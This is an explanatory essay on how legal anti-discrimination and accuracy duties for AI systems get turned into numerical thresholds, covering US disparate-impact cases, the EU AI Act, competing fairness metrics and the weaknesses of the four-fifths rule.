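# Metric thresholds in AI regulation: how legal duties become numbers, and when passing the test fails to prevent the harm

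## What discrimination law asks and what a metric can show

A metric is a quantity computed from an AI system's inputs, outputs or results, such as its error rate. A threshold is the value of a metric at which a legal or practical consequence changes, such as whether an agency opens an investigation or a firm is free to sell its product. Most legal duties that apply to AI systems do not specify a threshold. For example, a statute prohibits employers from discriminating but leaves regulators, auditors and firms to decide what to measure and where to set the threshold. A system can meet the threshold they choose and still cause the harm that the duty is meant to prevent.

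Suppose an employer buys a program that reads CVs, scores each applicant and sends everyone above a fixed pass mark to an interview. Two hundred men and one hundred women apply, and 80 of the men and 30 of the women pass. The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who receive the favourable outcome, here 40% for men and 30% for women. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so for women it is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, an American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact, though the ratio here would be exactly 0.8 if two more women had passed.

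Women are a protected group here, meaning that they share a characteristic (sex) on which the law forbids discrimination. The figure of 0.75 doesn't show why fewer of them got through. *How to use the Artificial Intelligence Act to investigate AI bias* (Mittelstadt, 2024), a handbook for Europe's national equality bodies, describes one possible cause, in which a screening system learns that career breaks are linked to poor later performance and so marks down people who took parental leave. Alternatively, fewer of the women may have had a skill the job really needs. A court could reach opposite results depending on which explanation is correct.

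### The American test

In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids two kinds of employment discrimination. Disparate treatment is intentional discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group and the employer cannot adequately justify it. The Supreme Court described both in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009).

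Disparate impact goes back to the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The case concerned a North Carolina generating station with 95 employees, 14 of them Black. Before Title VII took effect in July 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers there only in the labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other four operating departments. The company dropped that policy in 1965 and began to require a high-school diploma for transfer out of the labour department. On the day Title VII took effect, it also began to require new employees in the other departments to pass two aptitude tests. A few months later, it let existing employees without a diploma qualify for transfer by passing two tests instead. The lower courts found no intention to discriminate, and the Supreme Court did not overturn that finding. It still ruled against the company,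 because the requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate and the company had not shown that they were related to job performance.

The Court relied on rough statistics, none of them from Duke Power's own applicants. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in North Carolina had finished high school, a ratio of 0.35. In an earlier case about a set of tests that included the two Duke Power used, 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed, a ratio of 0.10. The Court didn't say how large a gap had to be to become unlawful, and with gaps this wide it hardly needed to. It focused more on whether the company had a good reason for its requirements, and the evidence for one was weak. White employees who had joined before the diploma rule were still working satisfactorily and winning promotion. Over about sixteen months, non-graduates' share of promotions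 among white employees nearly matched their share of the white workforce.

Congress wrote a version of this scheme into the statute with the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful employment practices* (1995), the complainant must first demonstrate that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". An employer who does so can still lose if the complainant points to another practice that serves the same legitimate purpose with a smaller disparity (usually called a less discriminatory alternative) and the employer refuses to adopt it.

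Title VII also limits how an employer may correct a poor result. It does not require preferential treatment to correct an imbalance in a workforce, and since 1991 it has barred employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different pass marks, on the basis of race or sex. If the CV program counts as an employment test, the employer could not lawfully lower the pass mark only for women to get the two extra women through.

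In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are unconstitutional as the federal employment agency, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), interprets them. The National Law Review (2026) noted in *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* that the opinion neither amends Title VII nor ends private claims.

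### The European test

European Union law makes a similar distinction but defines the two categories differently. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favourably than someone in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. It does not require intent, as Meding (2025) explains in *It's complicated*, so it covers some conduct that American law would not class as disparate treatment. Indirect discrimination, the counterpart of disparate impact, arises when an apparently neutral rule puts members of a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with other people. Whoever applies the rule can defend it by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary, a test known as proportionality.

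In the hiring example, the employer would say that it wants people who will do the job well, and nobody would dispute that this aim is legitimate. The argument would be about whether marking down career breaks finds better workers and, if it does, whether a short work sample could find them just as well with less disadvantage to women.

European courts have mostly declined to say how large a particular disadvantage must be. Mittelstadt lists phrases that judges have used instead, such as "considerably more", "far more" and "almost exclusively women", and thinks they are difficult if not impossible to turn into numerical thresholds. Calegari, in *AI Fairness Compliance* (2025), says the lack of clear-cut numbers is deliberate, because European judges are supposed to assess each case in light of all its circumstances. One of her examples is a model that uses only academic scores to flag students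 as at risk. Students from poorer backgrounds may score lower because of how the authorities fund their schools, or because their region offers few preparatory courses. Someone has to decide on legal and social grounds whether such factors belong in the comparison before software can compute it.

### Where statistics help

Under either test, statistics matter most at the start, when the complainant has to show a disparity. This requires choosing a population for comparison. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the example of women firefighters in Brooklyn. Their numbers could be compared with the population of Brooklyn, which the firefighters serve, or with that of New York City, from which the fire department recruits. Some claims have failed because the complainant chose too broad a population. In other cases courts have accepted figures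 for the general population, as the Supreme Court did with census data in *Griggs*.

The CV program raises the same difficulty. Suppose that 20 of the women and 10 of the men who applied lack a licence that the employer lists as a requirement, and that the program rejected all of them. Without these applicants, the selection rates become 30 of 80 for women (37.5%) and 80 of 190 for men (42.1%). The impact ratio rises to 0.89, even though the program has not changed. Whether to exclude them depends on whether the job really needs the licence, but that is the question of job-relatedness, which was meant to come second.

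An employer can assess job-relatedness by checking whether scores predict later performance. The EEOC's 1970 guidelines, which the Court cited in *Griggs*, called for data showing that a test was predictive of, or significantly correlated with, important elements of work behaviour. The correlation is only as reliable as the employer's record of who works well. If managers give lower ratings to people who have taken parental leave, a program that marks down career breaks will predict those ratings well. A judge still has to decide whether the ratings measure job performance and how strong the correlation must be.

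An analyst can compare the disparity and accuracy of an alternative program with those of the employer's. But if the alternative is slightly less accurate and treats the groups much more evenly, the comparison will not settle whether it still serves the employer's legitimate needs. Watkins and colleagues conclude that computer scientists can help establish statistical evidence, but that a finding of disparate impact still requires legal expertise. That seems right, although statisticians can also study whether a test predicts performance, which gives them a larger role than the paper's emphasis on the first step suggests.

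### Connecticut v. Teal

An employer that selects in stages can produce several impact ratios, which may conflict. The leading American case on this is the Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). In December 1978 Connecticut gave a written exam to 329 candidates for promotion to Welfare Eligibility Supervisor. Four Black employees who had held that post provisionally for almost two years failed, which ended their candidacy. Black candidates scored 6.7 points lower on average than white candidates. The state had set the pass mark at 65, below the mean score of 70.4, apparently to reduce the exam's effect on Black candidates, but they still passed at only 68% of the white rate.

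The four employees sued. More than a year later, and about a month before trial, the state made its promotions from the list of people who had passed. It did so with what the court of appeals described as an affirmative-action programme, a label that the state disputed. The counts in the Supreme Court's opinion allow a calculation for each stage:

| Stage | Black candidates | White candidates | Black rate divided by white rate |
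|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the examination | 26 of 48 (54.2%) | 206 of 259 (79.5%) | 0.68 |
| Promoted, among those who passed | 11 of 26 (42.3%) | 35 of 206 (17.0%) | 2.49 |
| Promoted, among all who sat it | 11 of 48 (22.9%) | 35 of 259 (13.5%) | 1.70 |

Connecticut argued that the last row, its "bottom line", was a complete defence. The trial court agreed, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument by five votes to four.

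Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, relied on the wording of Title VII, which forbids practices that would deprive "any individual" of employment opportunities. He read the statute as protecting each person who faces the barrier, so an employer cannot make up for shutting out one Black candidate by promoting another. At the white pass rate, about 38 Black candidates would have passed instead of 26, and the 11 promotions did not help the other dozen. The people the examination excluded had a claim unless the state could show that it measured skills a supervisor needs. Brennan also cited an older case about an employer that refused to hire women with preschool children. Women held 75 to 80 percent of the posts in question, so a count of women hired would not have suggested discrimination. The Court had still held that the rule violated Title VII unless the employer could show that it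 was a genuine requirement of the job.

Justice Powell argued in dissent that plaintiffs in a disparate-impact case prove harm to an individual by inference from figures about a group. Because the four employees had relied on group figures for the examination, he reasoned, they could hardly stop the state from answering with group figures for the whole process, which showed Black candidates doing better than white ones. This is a serious argument, and most of the lower courts that had directly addressed the question had reached the same conclusion. But Powell assumed that Title VII protects the group's final total. If the wrong is excluding a person with a test unrelated to the job, the examination figures are evidence of that wrong, and the promotion figures show only how the state treated the candidates who were left.

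The 1991 Act is consistent with the majority's view, since it requires a complainant to show that each challenged practice causes a disparate impact. As an exception, a court may treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. An employer that uses a CV screener, then an online test, then an interview should therefore expect claims about any one of them. A single model that combines hundreds of features is a harder case and might well fall under the exception.

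### Four legal roles for a number

Legislators and agencies can use a number as a trigger for scrutiny, a figure to disclose, evidence (which the law may strengthen into a presumption) or a safe harbour. Connecticut's promotion figures came up in three of these four legal roles in a single lawsuit.

The federal agencies used such figures to decide which employers to pursue. In their Uniform Guidelines of 1978, they said they would not usually take enforcement action over one component of a selection process if the process as a whole had no adverse impact. They later wrote that this bottom-line concept was "not a rule of law". Even if the agencies took no action, a rejected candidate could still sue, and the employer's conduct could still be unlawful.

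A firm breaches a duty to disclose by failing to produce the figure. If its impact ratio is 0.5, it complies as long as it publishes 0.5, which is largely how New York City's law on automated hiring tools works. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to disclose to officials. Providers of high-risk systems must keep technical documentation, and the equality bodies that each country has named for the purpose can demand to see it. Mittelstadt advises these bodies to ask specifically for the results of bias tests. A disclosure duty does little unless somebody reads the figure and has the power to act on it.

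A court weighs a number offered as evidence along with all the other evidence. The majority in *Teal* accepted that a racially balanced workforce can sometimes help an employer answer a charge of intentional discrimination, even though it did not answer the claim about the examination. A presumption is stronger, because the law draws a conclusion from a fact unless someone rebuts it. In European discrimination cases, according to Mittelstadt, statistics showing a gap between groups can help move the burden of proof from the claimant to the accused party.

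Presumptions can also favour the firm. A provider that follows the AI Act's harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the European Commission's request, is presumed to comply with the Act. Mittelstadt expects those standards to supply methods for measuring bias but not to set how much bias is unlawful. If so, a firm could gain the presumption by measuring bias in the approved way, whatever the results showed about discrimination.

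A safe harbour goes further and protects a firm from liability once it meets a stated condition. Connecticut asked for one, with the Justice Department's support, and the Court refused. The Senate had debated a similar protection in 1964, when Senator John Tower proposed an amendment to protect professionally developed ability tests. Senator Clifford Case replied that an employer could then use any test, good or bad, as long as professionals had designed it: "Discrimination could actually exist under the guise of compliance with the statute." The Senate voted the amendment down and passed a reworded one two days later. In *Griggs*, the Court read the reworded text as protecting only job-related tests.

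### Why regulators want numbers, and Goodhart's law

Case's objection applies to many numerical rules, yet regulators keep writing them for good reasons, one of which is predictability. A firm can check its program against a target of 0.8 before using it, but if its duty is to avoid "considerably more" disadvantage, it has to guess what a judge will think. Mittelstadt makes the related point that harmonised standards spare providers from interpreting the AI Act's requirements themselves.

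Numbers are also easy to check. An impact ratio for two groups needs only four counts, while a proper study of whether a test predicts performance needs records of how people did after they were hired and someone competent to analyse them. An agency with the four counts from 500 employers could compute every ratio in an afternoon and investigate the lowest first. Watkins and colleagues note that the four-fifths rule is used because regulators are short of resources and work outside the courts. Because every employer uses the same formula, an agency or a job-seeker can also compare firms, which would be very hard to do from separate legal justifications.

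Critics of numerical thresholds tend to overlook that somebody still decides how much disparity is acceptable when the law sets no threshold. Mittelstadt expects that under the AI Act, AI providers will make much of that decision by default, through the documentation and risk assessments they write themselves. Even a crude public threshold takes some of that choice away from providers, who have the most to gain from a lenient answer.

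Goodhart's law is the standard warning against numerical targets. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once the authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, is too sweeping, because a measure can lose some of its value when it becomes a target and still be informative. The mechanisms behind the law are more useful than the popular version, and two of them matter most for discrimination metrics.

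One is that the metric is an imperfect proxy. The impact ratio stands in for the unjustified exclusion of people from a protected group, which is harder to observe, and the two can differ by chance alone, without anyone cheating. If the CV program gives each woman a 30% chance of passing and the men's selection rate is held at 40%, the expected number who pass in a round with a hundred women is 30. But in more than one round in three, 32 or more will pass by luck, which brings the ratio to at least 0.8. An employer that tried out ten such programs, each on a fresh set of applicants, would almost certainly find one that met the target. It would buy that one, and the ratio would probably fall back in the next round.

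The other mechanism is that people change their behaviour once the proxy carries a reward, and look for the easiest way to move the number. A month before trial, Connecticut made promotions that produced a favourable bottom line but left the examination unchanged. Meding describes a version sometimes called fairness hacking, in which software developers choose whichever of the many available fairness metrics makes their system look fair.

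In the hiring example, suppose that 40 of the 100 women who applied had career breaks, and that the program passed 4 of them and 26 of the other 60. The employer then adds a line to its advertisement saying that it prefers continuous employment. Thirty of the women with career breaks decide not to apply, including 3 of the 4 who would have passed, while the men apply as before. Of the 70 women who still apply, 27 pass, a selection rate of 38.6%. The impact ratio rises from 0.75 to 0.96, above the four-fifths threshold, even though three fewer women get an interview.

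## Choosing what to measure

The impact ratio depends only on the share of each group that passes. An employer that picked its interviewees by lottery would usually have a ratio close to 1, even if it turned away its best applicants. Other metrics count errors, but each counts only certain kinds, so whoever chooses the metric also decides which errors matter. The European Union's AI Act leaves most of that choice to the firms it regulates.

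### The duty of "appropriate" accuracy

The Act's accuracy duty covers high-risk AI systems. Some are high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists their use, for example in hiring, education or law enforcement. Others are products, or safety components of products, that already need an outside assessment under EU safety law, as many medical devices do. Article 15 requires all of them to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", for which it sets no minimum, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider, the firm that develops the system and puts it on the market, must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use.

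The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the Act's technical standards. It defines accuracy in those standards as a system's ability to perform the task its developers designed it for, and explains that statistical accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, is only one way to measure that ability.

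The Commission's text of *Article 9*, the provision on risk management, requires providers to test each system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that are appropriate to its intended purpose. For example, a provider might decide before testing that it must be 95% confident that its system finds at least nine in ten cancers. Fixing the metric in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering one after seeing the results. But the provider still chooses the metric, and in most cases it may also assess its own compliance. The main check is the documentation required by the Act's *Annex 4*, in which the provider must explain why its metrics are appropriate and report accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used.

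These duties do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, sixteen months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 to products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For medical devices and some other products, the Commission can limit parts of Articles 9 to 15 where existing product law protects people at least as well.

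The standards were late, which was one reason for the delay. The Commission had asked for them by 31 August 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that a draft which did well in public consultation could skip the formal vote, and that they would deal with any comments in the next version. They had planned a joint standard for accuracy and robustness, numbered prEN 18229-2. According to the catalogue entries in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, that number now belongs to a draft on transparency, and accuracy is covered separately by prEN 18229-4. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the German standards body's listing, dates the accuracy project to 4 August 2026, almost a year after the Commission's deadline.

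In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) expect the finished standard to cover procedure, such as how to select and validate a metric, and to leave providers to decide how much error is acceptable. Mittelstadt expects the same of the standards on bias.

### A system that never finds cancer

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues divide the assessment of accuracy into four choices: which metrics to use, how to balance them against each other, what data to measure them on, and what score is good enough. Their running example is software that looks for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs of moles. If 200 of 100,000 users have melanoma, a program that tells everyone they don't have it is 99.8% accurate, even though it misses every cancer.

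Two other programs do find cancers. A cautious one detects 90% of melanomas and wrongly flags 5% of healthy users, while a selective one detects 80% and wrongly flags 1%.

| Per 100,000 users | Clears everyone | Cautious | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas missed | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 0 | 4,990 | 998 |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 95.0% | 99.0% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% | 80% |
| Precision | none | 3.5% | 13.8% |
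| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.07 | 0.24 |

Recall is the share of melanomas that the program finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of healthy people whom the program correctly clears. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The useless program scores highest on accuracy, the cautious one on balanced accuracy and the selective one on F1. A provider that had not chosen its metric beforehand could therefore defend any of the three programs with a respectable-looking score.

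The paper opens with a real app that supposedly detects melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. The headline it cites was about "ruling out cancer", which suggests another metric, the share of all-clears that are correct. If 0.2% of users have melanoma, the program that clears everyone also scores 99.8% on this metric. Melanoma is much more common among patients referred by a doctor for a suspicious mole, so the same score in that group would be much stronger evidence that the app works.

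The second choice is how to balance metrics. Switching from the selective program to the cautious one, for example, finds 20 more melanomas but causes 3,992 more false alarms, or about 200 for each extra cancer. A false alarm means an anxious wait and an unnecessary appointment, while a missed melanoma can kill. An analyst could multiply missed cancers by some factor to reflect this difference, but Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that any such factor assumes one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health service.

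Combined scores involve the same judgement but make it harder to see. The F-score has a parameter, β, that sets how much recall counts relative to precision, and F1 sets β to 1. In this example, the cautious program scores higher than the selective one only when β is above about 12. A doctor could have a firm view on whether finding one more cancer is worth 200 false alarms and still not know which β to ask for. Reporting recall and precision separately keeps the trade-off visible, but the provider then needs a threshold for each.

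The third choice is the test data. Developers usually try to give the test set the same proportions of men and women, or healthy and sick people, for example, as the full dataset. Balancing sex, ethnicity, age and diagnosis at once requires either a very large dataset or a compromise that matches the proportions for each characteristic but not for their combinations. Developers also have to consider less obvious factors, such as which devices took the photographs and whether several images come from the same patient. If a patient's photographs appear in both the training data and the test set, the score may overstate how well the program will do on new patients.

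Small samples make this worse. If the test set contains 50 melanomas and the program finds 45, its recall is 90%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. If five of those melanomas are on dark skin and the program finds four, the plausible range for dark skin is 38% to 96%. The provider can report 80% recall for that group, as Annex IV seems to require, but the program's true recall on dark skin would still be largely unknown.

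Finally, the score software needs depends on its use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software replacing dermatologists' yearly check-ups of high-risk patients should outperform the dermatologists. If it only supplements ordinary visits to a general practitioner, a lower score may do. They conclude that prescriptive metrics and uniform thresholds cannot work because the Act covers such varied uses. That is right for the Act as a whole, but a standard could still set a number for one use, such as a minimum recall for software that replaces a dermatologist's check-up. The Commission's request asks for metrics and "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of system where they are justified. CEN and CENELEC have at least begun to write standards for narrower tasks. CEN's draft *prEN 18281*, released for public comment in March 2026, includes guidance on selecting evaluation methods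 for computer vision.

### Why fairness metrics conflict

A system can score well overall and still make most of its mistakes about one group. Fairness metrics compare groups, and three kinds are common. Equal selection rates require the system to select the same share of each group. Equal error rates require each group to have the same false positive rate (the share of people without the predicted condition whom the system flags) and the same false negative rate (the share of people with the condition whom it misses). Equal predictive value requires a flag to be equally reliable for everyone, so the share of flagged people who have the condition, called the positive predictive value or precision, must match across groups.

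All three sound reasonable, but a system usually can't satisfy them together if the base rate (how common the predicted outcome is) differs between groups. Meding notes that this limit is mathematical, so better engineering will not remove it.

Suppose a court uses a program to predict which defendants will be arrested again within two years. In a group of n defendants, let p be the base rate, meaning the fraction who are arrested again in that time. Let FPR, FNR and PPV be the program's false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value for the group.

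1. In this group, np people will be arrested again, and the program correctly flags np × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. Correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong flags for each correct one. The number of wrong flags is therefore np × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The other n(1 − p) people will not be arrested again. Dividing the number of wrong flags by n(1 − p) gives the false positive rate:

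FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Alexandra Chouldechova used this identity in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the last two factors are the same for both groups, so their false positive rates can match only if p matches too. The only exception for a useful program is a PPV of 1, which means no false alarms.

With a PPV of 0.6, an FNR of 0.4 and base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, the numbers come out like this:

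| Per 1,000 defendants | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 300 (30%) |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |
| Flagged overall | 50% | 30% |

A flag is equally reliable in both groups, but a defendant who would not go on to be arrested is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The court could lower group A's false positive rate to 17% without changing the predictive value, but the program would then fail to flag 74% of the people in group A who go on to be arrested, compared with 40% in group B.

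Equalising the error rates creates a gap in how often flags are correct. With a false negative rate of 40% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, flags would be correct 75% of the time in group A but only 56% in group B. Selection rates would still differ, at 40% and 32%.

How much this conflict matters in practice depends on the gap in base rates. If the base rates were 50% and 48%, equal predictive value and equal false negative rates would leave false positive rates of 40% and 37%, a difference few people would sue over. The conflict is serious when groups differ a lot in the recorded outcome, and people tend to suspect discrimination already in those cases.

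The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a commercial risk score used by courts in Broward County, Florida. *Machine Bias* (2016), by Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica, reported that among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants but only 23% of the white ones as medium or high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that the score was about equally reliable for both groups. Of the defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white ones had reoffended. Both sets of figures were correct. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so something close to this pattern was bound to appear.

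Choosing between the metrics means deciding who should bear the errors. If a high score can keep someone in jail, a false positive can seriously harm a person who would not have reoffended, so there is a good case for prioritizing the false positive rate. In hiring, an employer may not be able to calculate error rates, because it never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed. It always knows its selection rates, which is one reason American disparate-impact cases usually start with them.

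### Choosing what to predict

Error rates and predictive value can also mislead if the recorded outcome is a poor measure of reoffending. ProPublica and Northpointe both counted defendants as reoffenders if they faced new criminal charges. If police arrest people more readily in Black neighbourhoods, some of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and none of the metrics above would detect it.

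In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues measured a problem of this kind in commercial software that American hospitals used to choose patients for a programme of extra care. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. It predicted costs well for both races, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs.

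At the score that led to automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. The health system had been spending about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of illnesses, so the Black patients looked healthier than they were. Removing this disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

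The researchers used the same data to train one model to predict cost and another to predict active chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14% of the highest-risk group in the cost model and 27% in the chronic conditions model. An auditor who checked the original software against its own target would have passed it. Under the AI Act's wider meaning of accuracy, the problem would count only if the provider, who writes the description of the task, had described it as finding sick patients.

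### Groups within groups

An auditor with a sound metric and a sound target still has to decide which groups to compare. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of four groups and selects the following numbers:

| Selected | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Black | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Both races | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) |

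The impact ratio is 1.0 by race and 1.0 by sex. But the employer selects Black men and white women at two-thirds the rate of white men and Black women, so the intersectional ratio is 0.67, below the four-fifths threshold. An audit that reports race and sex separately would miss this disparity.

Courts may miss it too. In *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the European Court of Justice refused to find discrimination based on age and sexual orientation combined when neither ground was enough alone. Meding considers it an open question whether the Court recognises intersectional discrimination at all. A Black man rejected in this example would have trouble winning a claim based on race alone, because the employer could point to the Black women it selected.

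But checking every combination can leave few people in each subgroup and make false alarms likely. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups, so 1,000 applicants would give an average of 25 in each. If an auditor tested every subgroup with a method that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, and the tests were independent, there would be about an 87% chance of at least one false alarm even with an even-handed employer. Calegari similarly warns about searching through every combination of attributes. Auditors can reduce the risk by naming in advance the combinations they have reason to worry about, and by checking suspicious results on new applicants. A separate difficulty is that firms need to know people's race, age and so on before they can do any of this.

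### Conditional demographic disparity

In *Why fairness cannot be automated* (2021), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed conditional demographic disparity as a metric for European discrimination cases. It builds on demographic disparity, which subtracts a group's share of the accepted applicants from its share of the rejected ones. In the CV example from the previous section, women made up 70 of the 190 people rejected (36.8%) and 30 of the 110 accepted (27.3%), a disparity of 9.6 percentage points. Conditional demographic disparity repeats the calculation within subgroups of people who are alike in some relevant respect, such as having applied to the same department, and then averages the results. The version Calegari uses gives larger subgroups more weight.

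Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973 are the standard example of why it can help to break down an overall figure. Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. *Sex bias in graduate admissions* (1975), by Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell, found that the gap largely disappeared, and even reversed slightly, after accounting for department. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Anyone looking only at the university-wide figures could have wrongly concluded that admissions committees were favouring men.

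Wachter and her co-authors argue that their metric suits the case-by-case approach of European courts, because it gives judges a consistent starting point without deciding whether a disparity is unlawful. *Bias preservation in machine learning* (2021) adds that metrics based on error rates treat the recorded outcomes as correct, so a system can satisfy them while reproducing any discrimination in those records. Conditional demographic disparity is calculated only from who was accepted and rejected, so using it would not have required anyone to decide whether cost was a good measure of health.

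The weak point is the choice of what to hold constant, because the conditioning variable may itself carry discrimination. Suppose that in the CV example only 10 of the 200 men had career breaks, compared with 40 of the 100 women, and that 1 of those men passed, along with 79 of the other 190. The employer proposes to condition on career breaks:

| Applicants | Women passed | Men passed | Women's share of rejected | Women's share of accepted | Disparity (percentage points) |
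|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With career breaks | 4 of 40 | 1 of 10 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 0.0 |
| Without career breaks | 26 of 60 | 79 of 190 | 23.4% | 24.8% | −1.3 |
| Weighted average | | | | | −1.1 |

The 9.6-point disparity against women has become a 1.1-point disparity in their favour, although the program has not changed. It still rejects nine out of ten people with career breaks, most of whom are women. If it does so because it marks down parental leave, the employer has removed from the comparison the very thing a court should examine.

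This objection applies even to the Berkeley figures. Bickel and his colleagues thought that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards the more crowded fields. Conditioning on department is a fair way to test whether admissions committees treated men and women differently, but a much less fair way to explain why women had a smaller chance of a place, since the university also decides how many places each department gets.

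Calegari would let an employer condition only on factors supported by legal norms and by people with a stake in the decision, which should stop it from choosing whichever factors make its figures look best. This rule won't resolve a disagreement about career breaks, though, just as statistics couldn't settle whether the job needed a licence. An auditor should therefore report the disparity before and after conditioning, and name the variable used. In this example, a judge would see a disparity of 9.6 points before conditioning and −1.1 points after, and could ask the employer to show that people who have taken career breaks do the job less well.

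## Setting the threshold: the four-fifths rule and statistical tests

A judge who knows the size of a disparity still has to decide whether it is large enough to need an explanation. American regulators and courts have mostly used the four-fifths rule and significance tests, which estimate how likely chance alone would be to produce the gap. The two methods often give different results, as they do for the CV program, whose impact ratio for women was 0.75.

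### A compromise from California

In 1971 California's Fair Employment Practice Commission convened a panel of 32 professionals to advise it on employment tests. The commission's guidelines, published in October 1972, were the first official document to contain an 80% test. Dan Biddle's *Adverse Impact and Test Validation* (2005) traces the number to two compromises. The panel wanted a statistical test but knew that the commission's staff could not easily run one, and some members favoured a threshold of 70% while others favoured 90%. Neither compromise was based on evidence about how large a gap discrimination tends to produce.

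In 1978 the EEOC, the Labor and Justice Departments and the Civil Service Commission adopted the four-fifths rule nationwide in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under section 4(D) (29 CFR 1607.4(D)), the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but not if it is above.

Section 4(D) has exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can still count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged members of one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, or if a special recruitment drive brought in unusual applicants from one group. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies can look at a longer period or at the results of the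 same test elsewhere. If an employer has kept no records and a group is underrepresented in the job, the agencies may infer adverse impact.

The exception for discouraged applicants would cover the employer whose advertisement asked for continuous employment and so kept women with career breaks from applying. But an agency would first have to notice that these women were discouraged, and the employer's ratio of 0.96 gives the agency no reason to investigate.

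In 1979 the agencies published questions and answers about the guidelines, in which they explained that the four-fifths rule was not a legal definition and that its purpose was to keep their attention on serious discrepancies. In one of their examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and 3 of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. The agencies would not act on these figures alone, because if the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher, at 20% against 18.75%.

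Courts have been just as cautious about the four-fifths rule. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices noted that it had only been a rule of thumb for the courts. Watkins and colleagues conclude that a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find disparate impact, and that judges give more weight to significance tests.

### How a rule of thumb became a software function

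Watkins and colleagues mainly criticise their own field, computer science. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2015), Michael Feldman, Sorelle Friedler and colleagues defined a dataset as having disparate impact if the minority's rate of favourable outcomes is no more than 0.8 times the majority's. Other researchers adopted the definition, and programmers built it into popular fairness toolkits. IBM's AI Fairness 360, for example, has a function called "disparate_impact" that returns the ratio of the two rates.

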